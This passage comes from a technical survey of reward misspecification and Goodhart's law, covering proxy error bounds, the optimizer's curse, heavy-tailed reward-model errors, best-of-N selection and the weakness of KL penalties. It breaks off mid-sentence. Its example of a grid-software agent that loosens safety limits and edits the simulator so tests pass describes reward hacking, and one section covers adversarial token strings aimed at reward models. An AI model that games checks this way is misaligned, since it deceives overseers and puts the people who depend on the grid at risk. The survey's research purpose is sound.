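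### Small errors on average

Engineers usually measure a learned reward's average error on a sample of data. That average can be tiny even if the policy that is optimal for the proxy spends nearly all its time in a state the proxy gets wrong. Suppose there are a million states, the sample covers them evenly, and the proxy is right in all but one, which it scores as 1 although its true reward is 0. The average error is one millionth. If the agent can go straight to that state and stay there, and the best alternative is worth 0.9 per step, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, optimizing the proxy loses 90 in discounted true reward.

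*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) gives a bound that makes this dependence explicit for problems with a single decision, such as choosing a response to a prompt. Suppose a response appears in the training data with probability p, and the proxy's error on it is e. This response alone contributes pe² to the mean squared error. If the root-mean-square error is d, then e can be as large as d/√p, so a proxy can be very wrong about rare responses and still have a low average error.

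One bound on the loss from picking the response with the highest learned reward is 2d√(C − 1). The coverage coefficient C is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest response that some candidate reward function would rank first. With d = 0.01 and a single prompt, the bound is 0.2 if that response makes up 1% of the data, and 20 if it makes up one millionth. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the loss can't exceed 1 anyway, so a bound of 20 guarantees nothing. If the data never include the response, the bound is infinite.

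Lee and colleagues measure d after subtracting the proxy's average error for each prompt. A reward model that overrates every response to a difficult question by the same amount still gives the best one the highest score, so d excludes this kind of error.

### A fitted reward that more data does not repair

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a small example in which a standard method of learning rewards fails in this way. There are four actions, with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Of the n comparisons in the data, n − 1 are between actions 1 and 2, and one is between actions 2 and 3. People usually choose the better action, with a probability that depends on the difference in reward.

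Action 2 is worse than action 3 by 1, so it has about a 27% chance of winning their only comparison. The reward model assumes that action 1 exceeds action 4 by the same amount as action 2 exceeds action 3, so if action 2 wins, the fitted model normally ranks both bad actions (1 and 2) above both good ones (3 and 4). An agent that maximizes the fitted reward then picks action 1 or 2 and loses at least 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above 1. With n = 1,000, the model may predict 999 of the comparisons about as well as possible, but only the remaining one provides evidence about whether the good actions are better than the bad ones.

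The example depends on that question appearing in only one comparison, however large the dataset grows. If it made up even 1% of the data, collecting more would eventually correct the mistake. The theorem is therefore about data coverage and does not show that learning from comparisons fails in general.

Zhu and colleagues also show how to avoid the failure without new data. Their method scores each action pessimistically, using the lowest reward reasonably consistent with the comparisons. Actions 1 and 2 score badly because their advantage over action 3 depends on a single comparison. Action 4's advantage over action 3 is well established because, under the model's assumptions, it equals action 1's advantage over action 2, which people have judged n − 1 times. With this method, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

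Pessimism guards against overestimates, which the uniform bound showed are more dangerous than underestimates. It also requires less coverage from the data. In the setting of Lee and colleagues, it replaces C with a coefficient that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. When coverage is good enough, pessimism may be unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for an agent that acts directly on the learned estimates, which takes less computation than pessimism.

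Zhu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. For more complicated reward models, their bound on the estimation error includes a term that does not shrink with more data, and they leave open whether the bound can be improved.

### Is the problem approximation or generalisation?

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum dialogue, discusses Yudkowsky's claim that perfectly maximising human ratings would be fatal because raters make systematic errors. One participant asks why a slightly inaccurate reward model should be catastrophic. The other replies that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. A proxy that is close to the true reward everywhere is safe, while one that is close in familiar situations and wildly wrong elsewhere causes trouble. The second participant adds that larger errors are sometimes tolerable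 where the proxy and the true reward are both very low, which fits the asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates.

The questioner offers a counterexample. At the age of 20, they tried to maximise the number of pages they read per day, and soon shifted to lighter books. To them, the measure seemed to have been imperfect all along, rather than to have failed in a new domain. By the uniform bound, though, a large loss requires a large error somewhere, and here it was in the score for light books. Page counts may have been a fair measure for the books they used to choose. Light books had always been available, but the questioner began choosing them more often.

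An error that is small relative to the range of rewards can be large relative to the differences between policies. In the environment of Marklund and colleagues, true rewards range from −1 to 20. A proxy that assigns 0.2 at the means instead of −1 is never wrong by more than 1.2, or about 6% of that range. But the best policy averages only 0.186 per step. The uniform bound allows a loss of 2.4 per step, and the proxy's optimal policy loses 1.186. The proxy fails even though nothing in this example is unfamiliar or outside the training data, because its error is too large for choosing between these policies.

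The two also disagree about whether more data would help. The questioner suggests that giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations might pin down every aspect of happiness that matters. The questioner would accept an AI that preferred simulated people to biological ones, but would be horrified if it preferred beings that act happy but feel nothing, an outcome the examples would perhaps rule out. The other replies that an AI could well acquire a concept of happiness much like ours without that concept becoming its goal, and that training it on ratings would more probably make it pursue the ratings themselves.

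### One wrong state in a million

Cross and colleagues ask how accurate a proxy must be, over all possible states of the world, to exclude the worst outcome. Their model leaves out time and discounting. An agent with a proxy r̂ changes the probabilities of the states, starting from a distribution in which every state is possible. They call a rule for doing this an optimiser, and a number k measures its optimisation pressure. An optimiser must meet these conditions:

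- At k = 0 the probabilities are unchanged.
- The expected proxy reward never falls as k rises.
- As k grows without limit, the probability concentrates on states whose proxy reward is close to the highest available, and the expected proxy reward approaches that highest value.

The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k r̂) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Cross and colleagues drop the η and call a proxy catastrophic when every optimiser, from every starting distribution, lowers the expected true reward to that of the worst state.

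In the finite model, both rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training guarantees only that the proxy differs from the true reward in at most a fraction β of the states. Theorem 4.1 covers the case in which the true rewards are not all equal and no state has a true reward of exactly 1. Then a catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. A smaller β allows no errors. If even one error is allowed, a proxy can give the worst state a score of 1 and be right about every other state, which makes the worst state the unique optimum.

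In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Turning one train slows it down, and turning both makes them crash.

| Switch settings | True reward | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

This proxy is right about three states out of four. Cross and colleagues point out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of switches, so the test soon has to be impossibly strict. With n switches there are 2ⁿ states, so 20 switches give 1,048,576. If the proxy is wrong about just one of these, a test that checks 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

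To see how optimisation pressure finds the error, let the true reward in a 20-switch junction be 0.9 times the fraction of switches set to straight. Turning all of them causes a crash worth 0, but the proxy scores this state as 1. The Boltzmann optimiser, starting with all states equally likely, gives these results:

| Optimisation pressure k | Expected true reward with a correct proxy | Expected true reward with one wrong state | Probability of the crash |
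|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.01% |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.8% |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 40 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 72% |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 95% |

Up to k = 20, the flawed proxy is almost as good as a correct one, because the crash starts out very improbable. Between k = 30 and k = 50, the crash becomes the most likely outcome. The same numbers apply to an agent penalised for straying from its starting behaviour, because the Boltzmann distribution maximises expected proxy reward minus 1/k times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance from the starting distribution. Engineers use such penalties when they train language models. Here the penalty keeps the agent safe only if it is strong, although the proxy's average error is the same at every penalty strength.

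Theorem 4.2 gives a more encouraging result for cases where some states are perfect, with a true reward of 1, and the true reward takes at least three different values. In these cases, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other state. If it were right about even one perfect state, that state would have the highest possible proxy score, and some optimiser could stay there. With 1,000 perfect states, this means at least 1,001 errors.

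This protection is limited. A proxy with one error could give the crash a score of 1, the same as the 1,000 perfect states. The Boltzmann optimiser, starting from equal probabilities, would then end up at the crash about once in 1,001 times. An optimiser that always settled on one top-scoring state could choose the crash every time. The proxy is therefore unsafe, though it isn't catastrophic, because not every optimiser fails. The theorem also depends on the cap at 1. If a proxy could score the crash as 1.1, one error would be enough again.

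A test that limited the size of errors would give a guarantee. If the two-switch proxy had to be within 0.2 of the true reward in every state, its optimum would have a true reward of at least 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. At worst, it would send train 2 the slow way, and it could never cause a crash.

### A spike that tests are unlikely to find

In the second model of Cross and colleagues, the world has n continuous quantities, each between 0 and 1, such as the positions of objects in a box. The true reward and the proxy are both continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the proxy is wrong by more than α with probability less than β when states are drawn from a fixed distribution with a probability density. By Theorem 5.1, every true reward has a catastrophic proxy that passes this test, however small the positive numbers α and β are.

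The proof constructs the proxy by altering the true reward. It first trims the highest and lowest values by less than α, so that no state still scores 1. It then adds a spike that rises to 1 at a state whose true reward is 0, and a downward spike to 0 somewhere else, because every reward in the model must span the whole range. Outside the spikes, the proxy differs from the true reward by less than α, and the spikes can be thin enough that the sampling distribution hits them with probability less than β. The only state that scores 1 on the proxy has a true reward of 0, and every optimiser ends up at or near it.

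For example, suppose each state is a single number x, sampled uniformly from 0 to 1, and the true reward is x. Take α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. The proxy equals x limited to the range 0.005 to 0.995, except that it rises to 1 as x falls from 0.0004 to 0 and drops to 0 as x rises from 0.9996 to 1. It is within 0.005 of the true reward for 99.92% of states, but its optimum is x = 0, the state with the lowest true reward.

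Requiring rewards to change gradually might exclude such a proxy when there is only one quantity, but may not when there are many. With one quantity, the proxy changes so abruptly that it looks contrived, whereas with many the spike can be wide. With 20 quantities, for example, a ball of radius 0.4 in the middle of the space spans 80% of each quantity's range but contains only about three ten-billionths of the volume. The proxy could rise gently across the whole ball, and a billion evenly sampled states would probably all miss it.

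The theorem requires a sampling distribution that gives every individual state zero probability. If one state were worse than all others, and testers knew which it was and always sampled it, no fully catastrophic proxy would pass. Cross and colleagues note that some proxies that pass would still bring the true reward arbitrarily close to zero, because their spikes could be right next to the tested state.

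### Existence and likelihood

As with tradeoff proxies, Cross and colleagues concede that these theorems show only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They call the proxy in their proof of Theorem 5.1 "not particularly natural" and expect that most natural proxies would be well aligned if the test were strict.

In the 20-switch junction, a random error in the proxy is much more likely to lead to a mediocre outcome than to the worst one. Suppose the proxy's single error falls on a random state and gives it a random score between 0 and 1. The chance that this makes the crash optimal is about one in ten million. The chance that it makes *some* wrong state optimal is about 10%, because any score above 0.9 is enough. That state's true reward would be 0.45 on average, half that of the best state.

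Real errors cluster in related states, because a designer usually writes a reward as a rule and a neural network scores similar states similarly. One correct rule about collisions can cover a million switch settings that nobody has checked, so the exponential growth in states is less alarming than it first appears. But a mistake in the rule also affects many settings at once.

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a bad proxy exists and a standard fitting method produces it about 27% of the time. However, they chose the data to make this happen, so the figure is not an estimate for real systems.

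Human ratings also err in consistent directions. In the dialogue's example, a theme park visitor spends 95% of the day in queues, but queues make up only about 30% of what the visitor later remembers. A reward model trained on such recollections would give too little weight to time spent in queues at every park. More ratings of the same kind would only make the model reproduce that error more precisely.

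## Why choosing among many options favours overrated ones

A single wrong score was enough to spoil the railway junction's proxy. Real proxies usually have small errors in all their scores. Even if these errors are random and favour no option, the option with the highest score tends to be one that the proxy overrates.

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and studied it in decision analysis, where people rank projects by estimated value. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the project with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 projects, the average shortfall is 2.04. It shrinks when the true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler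 corrected some of their simulation results in 2007, but this conclusion did not change.

In this example the disappointment is harmless, because all the projects are equally good. To tell whether optimising a proxy does harm, we need to know the true value of the chosen option, not just how overrated it is.

### Normally distributed errors

Suppose each option has a true reward r and a proxy score r̂ = r + x, where x is the error. Let r and x be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because r and x have the same distribution, on average half of any score comes from r. The expected true reward of the option with the highest score is therefore half its score.

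| Number of options N | Winner's average proxy score | Winner's average true reward | Average true reward of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The overrating grows with N, but so does the true reward of the chosen option. Choosing by proxy always achieves about 71% of what choosing by true reward would, so the designer still does better with more options.

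In general, the share of the score that comes from r is the variance of r divided by the sum of the variances of r and the error. If r has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 3, the share is a tenth. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods, which here means multiplying each score by this share. The adjustment removes the expected disappointment, but if all the errors have the same spread, it doesn't change the ranking, so the same option is still chosen.

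### Heavy-tailed errors

The outlook changes if very large errors are more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition of a heavy tail, in which the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) as t grows, for every positive c.

In a simple example, half the options are good, with r = 1, and half are bad, with r = −1. The error has a variance of 3 and follows a normal distribution, a Laplace distribution, or a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The Laplace distribution's tails shrink exponentially. Student's t is heavy-tailed because the probability of an error above t shrinks only in proportion to 1/t³. The table shows the average true reward of options with a given proxy score under each distribution.

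| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

To score 20, a good option needs an error of 19 and a bad one needs an error of 21. With normal errors, 21 is about 600,000 times less likely than 19, so an option that scores 20 is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, an error larger by 2 is about five times less likely, whatever the size of the original error. With Student's t errors, 21 is only 1.5 times less likely than 19, so the score is weak evidence that the option is good.

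Under the Student's t error, about one option in 107 scores above 5, one in 890 above 10 and one in 7,200 above 20. Choosing by proxy works well with ten options, but with a million it is hardly better than picking one at random. A Bayesian adjustment does change the choice here, because someone who knew the shape of the error would pick an option that scores close to 2 over any with a higher score.

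*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the user gets the one that a reward model scores highest. It proves that the same three outcomes occur whenever the true reward is bounded and the reward model's error is independent of it. As N grows, the expected true reward approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to the average with heavy-tailed errors.

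The advantage over a random choice can disappear slowly. For a Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, it eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), where N is the number of options. With ν = 3, halving the advantage takes eight times as many options. With ν = 30, N^(−1/ν) is still 0.81 at N = 512, and simulations with up to 512 options showed only improvement, although a decline must come eventually.

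### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, look at the options whose proxy scores are in the top fraction α, and ask how r and r̂ correlate within that group as α shrinks. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation goes to zero, so that further selection is useless, and a strong one if it becomes negative, so that further selection is harmful. Their main results for independent errors are:

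| Theorem | True reward r | Error x | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The correlation reaches zero and r levels off |
| 2 | Normal | Normal | The correlation approaches zero very slowly |
| 3 | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The correlation becomes negative and r returns to its average |
| 5 | Power law | Power law | The correlation approaches 1 if r has the heavier tail, and becomes negative if x does |

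For Theorem 1, suppose the errors average 0.1. Once the group includes only the top 10%, stricter selection leaves its average true reward at 0.90.

The correlation in Theorem 3 becomes negative because the error has a power-law tail. If the density of the error is proportional to 1/x⁴, errors above any large threshold t average 1.5t. Suppose only options that score at least 10 are kept. An option with r = 0 then needs an error of at least 10, so its score averages 15. An option with r = 1 needs an error of at least 9, so its error averages 13.5 and its score averages 14.5. The better options that remain therefore have lower scores on average.

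El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb that, for such errors, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between r and r̂ over all options. Under this rule, a designer can discard only about half the options at a correlation of 0.9, and can keep just the top 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors there is no such limit, so a designer can learn little from a high correlation alone about how far it is safe to optimise.

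The harmful stage can also start very late. In one example for Theorem 5, the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the true reward's, and the correlation turns negative only when the selection keeps about one option in four million. A test with a thousand options would not reveal the problem.

In all these cases, the proxy error's independence from the true reward limits the damage. A better option needs less luck to reach any given score, so it is at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. So even though strict selection can lose everything that milder selection gained, the expected true reward of the selected options can't fall below the average of all the options.

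### Errors that depend on the true reward

That guarantee no longer holds if some kinds of option have larger errors than others, even if the errors are not heavy-tailed. If the errors in the example of good and bad options are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for good options and 2 for bad ones, the proxy scores a good option above a bad one 81% of the time. Options that score 3 have an average true reward of 0.33, but the average falls to −0.33 at a score of 4 and −0.89 at 5. About one option in 265 scores above 4, so choosing the highest-scoring of a few hundred already tends to select a bad one.

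Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normally distributed, the winner's true reward approaches the value of r with the widest errors. Dependence between error and true reward therefore helps if the best options have the widest errors and hurts if the worst options do. In their simulations of the harmful case, best-of-N did worse than random choice, including in one setting where the proxy ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time.

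El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 6 shows that the loss can be unlimited. They construct a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the true reward r, but a heavier tail where r is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true reward goes to minus infinity. A designer who checked only the mean and variance of the errors would not detect the problem.

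Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse two kinds of dependence in more detail. In one, r and x are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the expected true reward is then roughly

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They assume that a is larger than b, so the true reward keeps rising with m even though the correlation within the selected group goes to zero. They call this combination benign. A negative covariance raises the true reward at a given score. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the winner's true reward is 71% of its score when c = 0.25, 80% when c = 0, and 100% when c = −0.25.

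But for a fixed number of options, the order is reversed. The highest-scoring of 100 options has an average true reward of 2.37, 2.24 and 2.17 respectively. A negative covariance also brings the scores closer together, so the selected option can be less overrated and still be a worse choice. If a + c were negative, selection would reduce the average true reward from the start, but r and r̂ would then be negatively correlated over all options, which would be visible in ordinary data.

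Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case is the harmful one. The true reward has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, the error has a power-law tail, and the largest errors occur where the true reward is close to 0. Among options that score above m, the expected true reward falls towards 0 in proportion to 1/m^(b−1) as m rises, where b here measures how light the tail is. Lighter tails make this decline faster, as they conclude, but the fraction of options that score above m shrinks at the same rate. The top 1% of options therefore have an average true reward of about 0.01 whatever b is, so the weight of the tail makes no difference to someone who chooses from a fixed number of options.

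Making a proxy more accurate can lower the winner's expected true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which r has a standard deviation of 1 and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. If the error is independent, the winner's expected true reward is a fifth of its score and grows without limit. If the error is removed from every option whose true reward lies outside the range from −1 to 1, the winner's expected true reward stops growing, because an enormous score is then far more likely to come from an option inside the range with a large error than from one outside it with no error. They give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the remaining errors are normal and very high scores therefore come mostly from options near the top of the range.

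Feedback between a system and its users is one plausible source of harmful dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender that adjusts its suggestions to what a user asks for, while those suggestions gradually change what the user wants. The proxy underestimates this influence. Across 100,000 randomly chosen versions of the recommender, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.8. The best version has a true reward of 56,539, but the one with the highest proxy score has a true reward of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as strong evidence about real recommenders.

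Errors can also depend on one another. Every policy that re-shelves parcels gets undeserved credit for the same reason, so 10³⁰ deterministic policies do not have 10³⁰ independent errors.

### Why a KL penalty does not prevent the failure

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty in language model training is meant to keep the new policy close to the base model it started from, where the reward model's scores should be reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy scores of the base model's responses are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

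Suppose the base model produces a response that scores above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy does so with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the base model. These rare responses add at least 10 to the average proxy reward, whatever t is. The KL divergence is roughly the probability of such a response multiplied by the logarithm of how much more likely it has become:

(10/t) × ln(10t²).

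The first factor shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows, so the cost goes to zero as t rises.

| Threshold t | Share of responses that score above t | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

At t = 1,000,000, the new policy behaves like the base model 99.999% of the time. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small KL divergence cannot change its average much, so the true return stays about the same while the proxy return is much higher than before. With normally distributed scores, a small KL divergence cannot produce such a large gain, because raising the average by 10 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 50.

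Kwa and colleagues also show that a language model can carry out such a policy. The reward depends only on the finished text, so they can multiply each complete text's probability by a factor determined only by its score, and then work out the word-by-word probabilities that produce the resulting distribution.

Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, by analogy with "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning. Here "catastrophic" means that the model's true return is no better than before training. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. With a fixed penalty, Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the divergence without limit, which may still raise the true reward. They think a true return close to the base model's is likely if engineers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hit a target, as they sometimes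 do.

The positive result needs stronger assumptions. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty towards zero raises the expected true reward without limit. A bounded proxy reward also rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but bounding can introduce other errors. For example, an agent that trades shares would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both received the minimum reward.

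The last column of the table shows a different penalty, the Rényi divergence of order 2. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a huge increase in the probability of a very rare response adds little to it. The Rényi divergence averages the ratio itself before taking the logarithm, so it rises with t. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting the Rényi divergence limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions. Their theorem does not guarantee any gain in true reward.

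### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or word fragments). They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on chat text were approximately normal. The results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous.

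Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that a chat model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The theorem instead describes a large gain in reward with a small KL divergence, though a better search might find higher scores. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, because the score is the sum of the true reward and the error.

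Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test the theory, they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10, which preserves the ranking of responses. They used a stronger reward model to stand in for the true reward. With a KL penalty, the policy's score from this stronger model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, it usually rose and levelled off.

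In another experiment, they trained a policy to attack a reward model with strings of tokens that need not mean anything. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's. A reward model's scores can therefore appear light-tailed on ordinary text but be heavy-tailed on the text that optimisation produces. Because the attack was deliberate and the reward model did not see the prompt, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect.

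Best-of-N depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, so Gui and colleagues measured how often the highest-ranked responses were correct. They tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks with checkable answers, and compared the accuracy of the top-scoring eighth of responses to each prompt with the average accuracy. The top eighth did worse than average in six of the 65 combinations of model and task set, and all six involved writing programs. With one model, Eurus 7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. With three others, including a 7B Starling model, choosing by score was worse than choosing at random, and the loss at N = 32 was between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

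Independent errors never make selection worse than random, so the errors behind these losses must have favoured incorrect programs. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that dependence between errors and true reward explains why other researchers have seen true reward fall during optimisation even though reward models appear light-tailed.

The shape of the score distribution predicted these failures poorly. Gui and colleagues tested how well different measurements predicted where limiting N would help, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spread of the scores in the tail rated 0.355, worse than chance. The accuracy of the top-ranked responses rated 0.983, and the model's overall ability to rank correct responses above incorrect ones rated 0.972.

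"Heavy tail" does not always mean the same thing, so comparisons with other measurements require care. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy when many responses score close to 1. They estimate the heaviness of the tail separately for each prompt and recommend more cautious selection when it is heavy.

Maier, Maier and David (*Take Goodhart Seriously*, 2025) argue from the theorems of El-Mhamdi and Hoang and of Majka and El-Mhamdi that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The first claim goes beyond the theorems, which give harmful outcomes for some joint distributions of reward and error and good outcomes for others. In 59 of Gui and colleagues' 65 combinations, the top-ranked responses were better than average, although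 there were only 32 responses per prompt.

The claim about the breaking point has firmer support, because Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on best-of-N until N approaches 1/δ. A fault in the top millionth of scores would be almost undetectable in a test with 32 responses, or even 10,000, but could still determine which response is chosen from ten million.

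## How much information a safe reward function would have to carry

One way to remove faults from a proxy is to give the agent more information about what people want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of bits a proxy must carry about the true reward for a very capable agent to optimise it safely. Depending on the environment, the bound can be a few bits or more than anyone could supply.

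### Outcomes, proxies and bits

In the model, the agent chooses a policy π, and the environment ρ produces an outcome o with probability ρ(o | π). There are no time steps, and each outcome is a complete record of what happens. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome would include every future request, all the incoming data, and every log from testing and running the code. The true reward r gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1.

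Marklund and colleagues call such a reward consequentialist because it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent produced it. Such rewards are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The theorem does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating what people do.

The designer supplies the proxy r̂ before anyone knows which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected r̂.

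Mutual information, written I(r; r̂), measures how much, on average, the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. If eight reward functions are equally likely, a proxy that identifies the right one carries 3 bits, and a proxy that narrows the choice to two carries 2. If a designer sends the agent a k-bit message, the resulting proxy can carry at most k bits. For a proxy that carries 2.3 million bits, letting the message length vary could shorten the average message by at most about 23 bits. When people teach the agent by choosing between two outcomes, each choice supplies at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million choices.

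### Catastrophe through competence

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two agents that know nothing about what people want. One also knows nothing about its environment, like a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and stay on the floor. The "contemporary value" is the best expected true reward that such an uninformed policy can achieve. They think of it as the value of the world before anyone deploys an AI.

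The other agent understands its environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to the true one. For example, if an untrained network scored every camera image, a superintelligent robot trying to see the highest-scoring images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The "primordial value" is the best expected true reward from optimising an unrelated reward function.

Marklund and colleagues are concerned with situations where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. In these situations, nearly all possible outcomes are worth about nothing to people. A competent agent with an arbitrary goal will end up in one of those outcomes, while an incompetent agent leaves the present world roughly as it is.

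The designer picks a safety threshold somewhere in this gap, and performance below the threshold counts as catastrophic. This covers milder failures than the word suggests, because if the threshold is set at the contemporary value, an agent only slightly worse than no agent counts as catastrophic. A catastrophic agent also need not be the worst possible one, since an agent that tried to minimise the true reward would usually do more harm.

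The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it now. An agent that does nothing preserves that value. An agent that acts at random almost certainly does too, because even getting a change to the code accepted takes considerable skill.

Now suppose the proxy rewards few outages and code that passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent therefore loosens the limits. The tests might detect the added risk, so the agent also modifies the simulator. The outage count falls and the tests pass, while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The utility could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

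### The bound

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy can bring it about. Its expected attainability is the average of this probability over the environments the agent might face. Let p be the highest expected attainability of any outcome, and let v be the safety threshold. Let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that an agent gets by optimising the unrelated reward. Theorem 1 states that a proxy can achieve an expected true reward of v or more only if

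I(r; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))].

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and b. For v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, it is 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.33 bits. Dividing this by p gives the total. The value of v is 0.5 throughout the table.

| Highest expected attainability p | Bound for b = 0.01 | Bound for b = 0.000001 | Bound for b = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
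|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits | 9.0 bits | 165 bits |
| One in a thousand | 290 bytes | 1.1 kilobytes | 21 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 0.29 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes | 21 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes | 21 terabytes |

The bound depends far more on attainability than on the baseline b. It grows a thousandfold if every outcome becomes a thousand times harder to attain, but only about fourfold if b falls from 0.01 to 0.000001.

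Meeting the bound is necessary but not sufficient for safety, because a proxy can carry more than enough bits and still be unsafe if they are the wrong ones. The bound also concerns an average over all the true rewards and environments the designer considers possible, so a proxy with too little information could turn out well by luck.

### Why the bits multiply

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple special case. There is an endless list of outcomes. Each has a 1% chance of being safe, which gives it a true reward of 1, and otherwise its true reward is 0. Each also has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, whether or not it is safe. Every policy leads to a single attainable outcome, and most policies lead to safe ones, so a policy chosen at random is usually safe. An agent that optimises an unrelated reward picks an attainable outcome without regard to safety,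 so it is safe only 1% of the time.

The proof has five steps:

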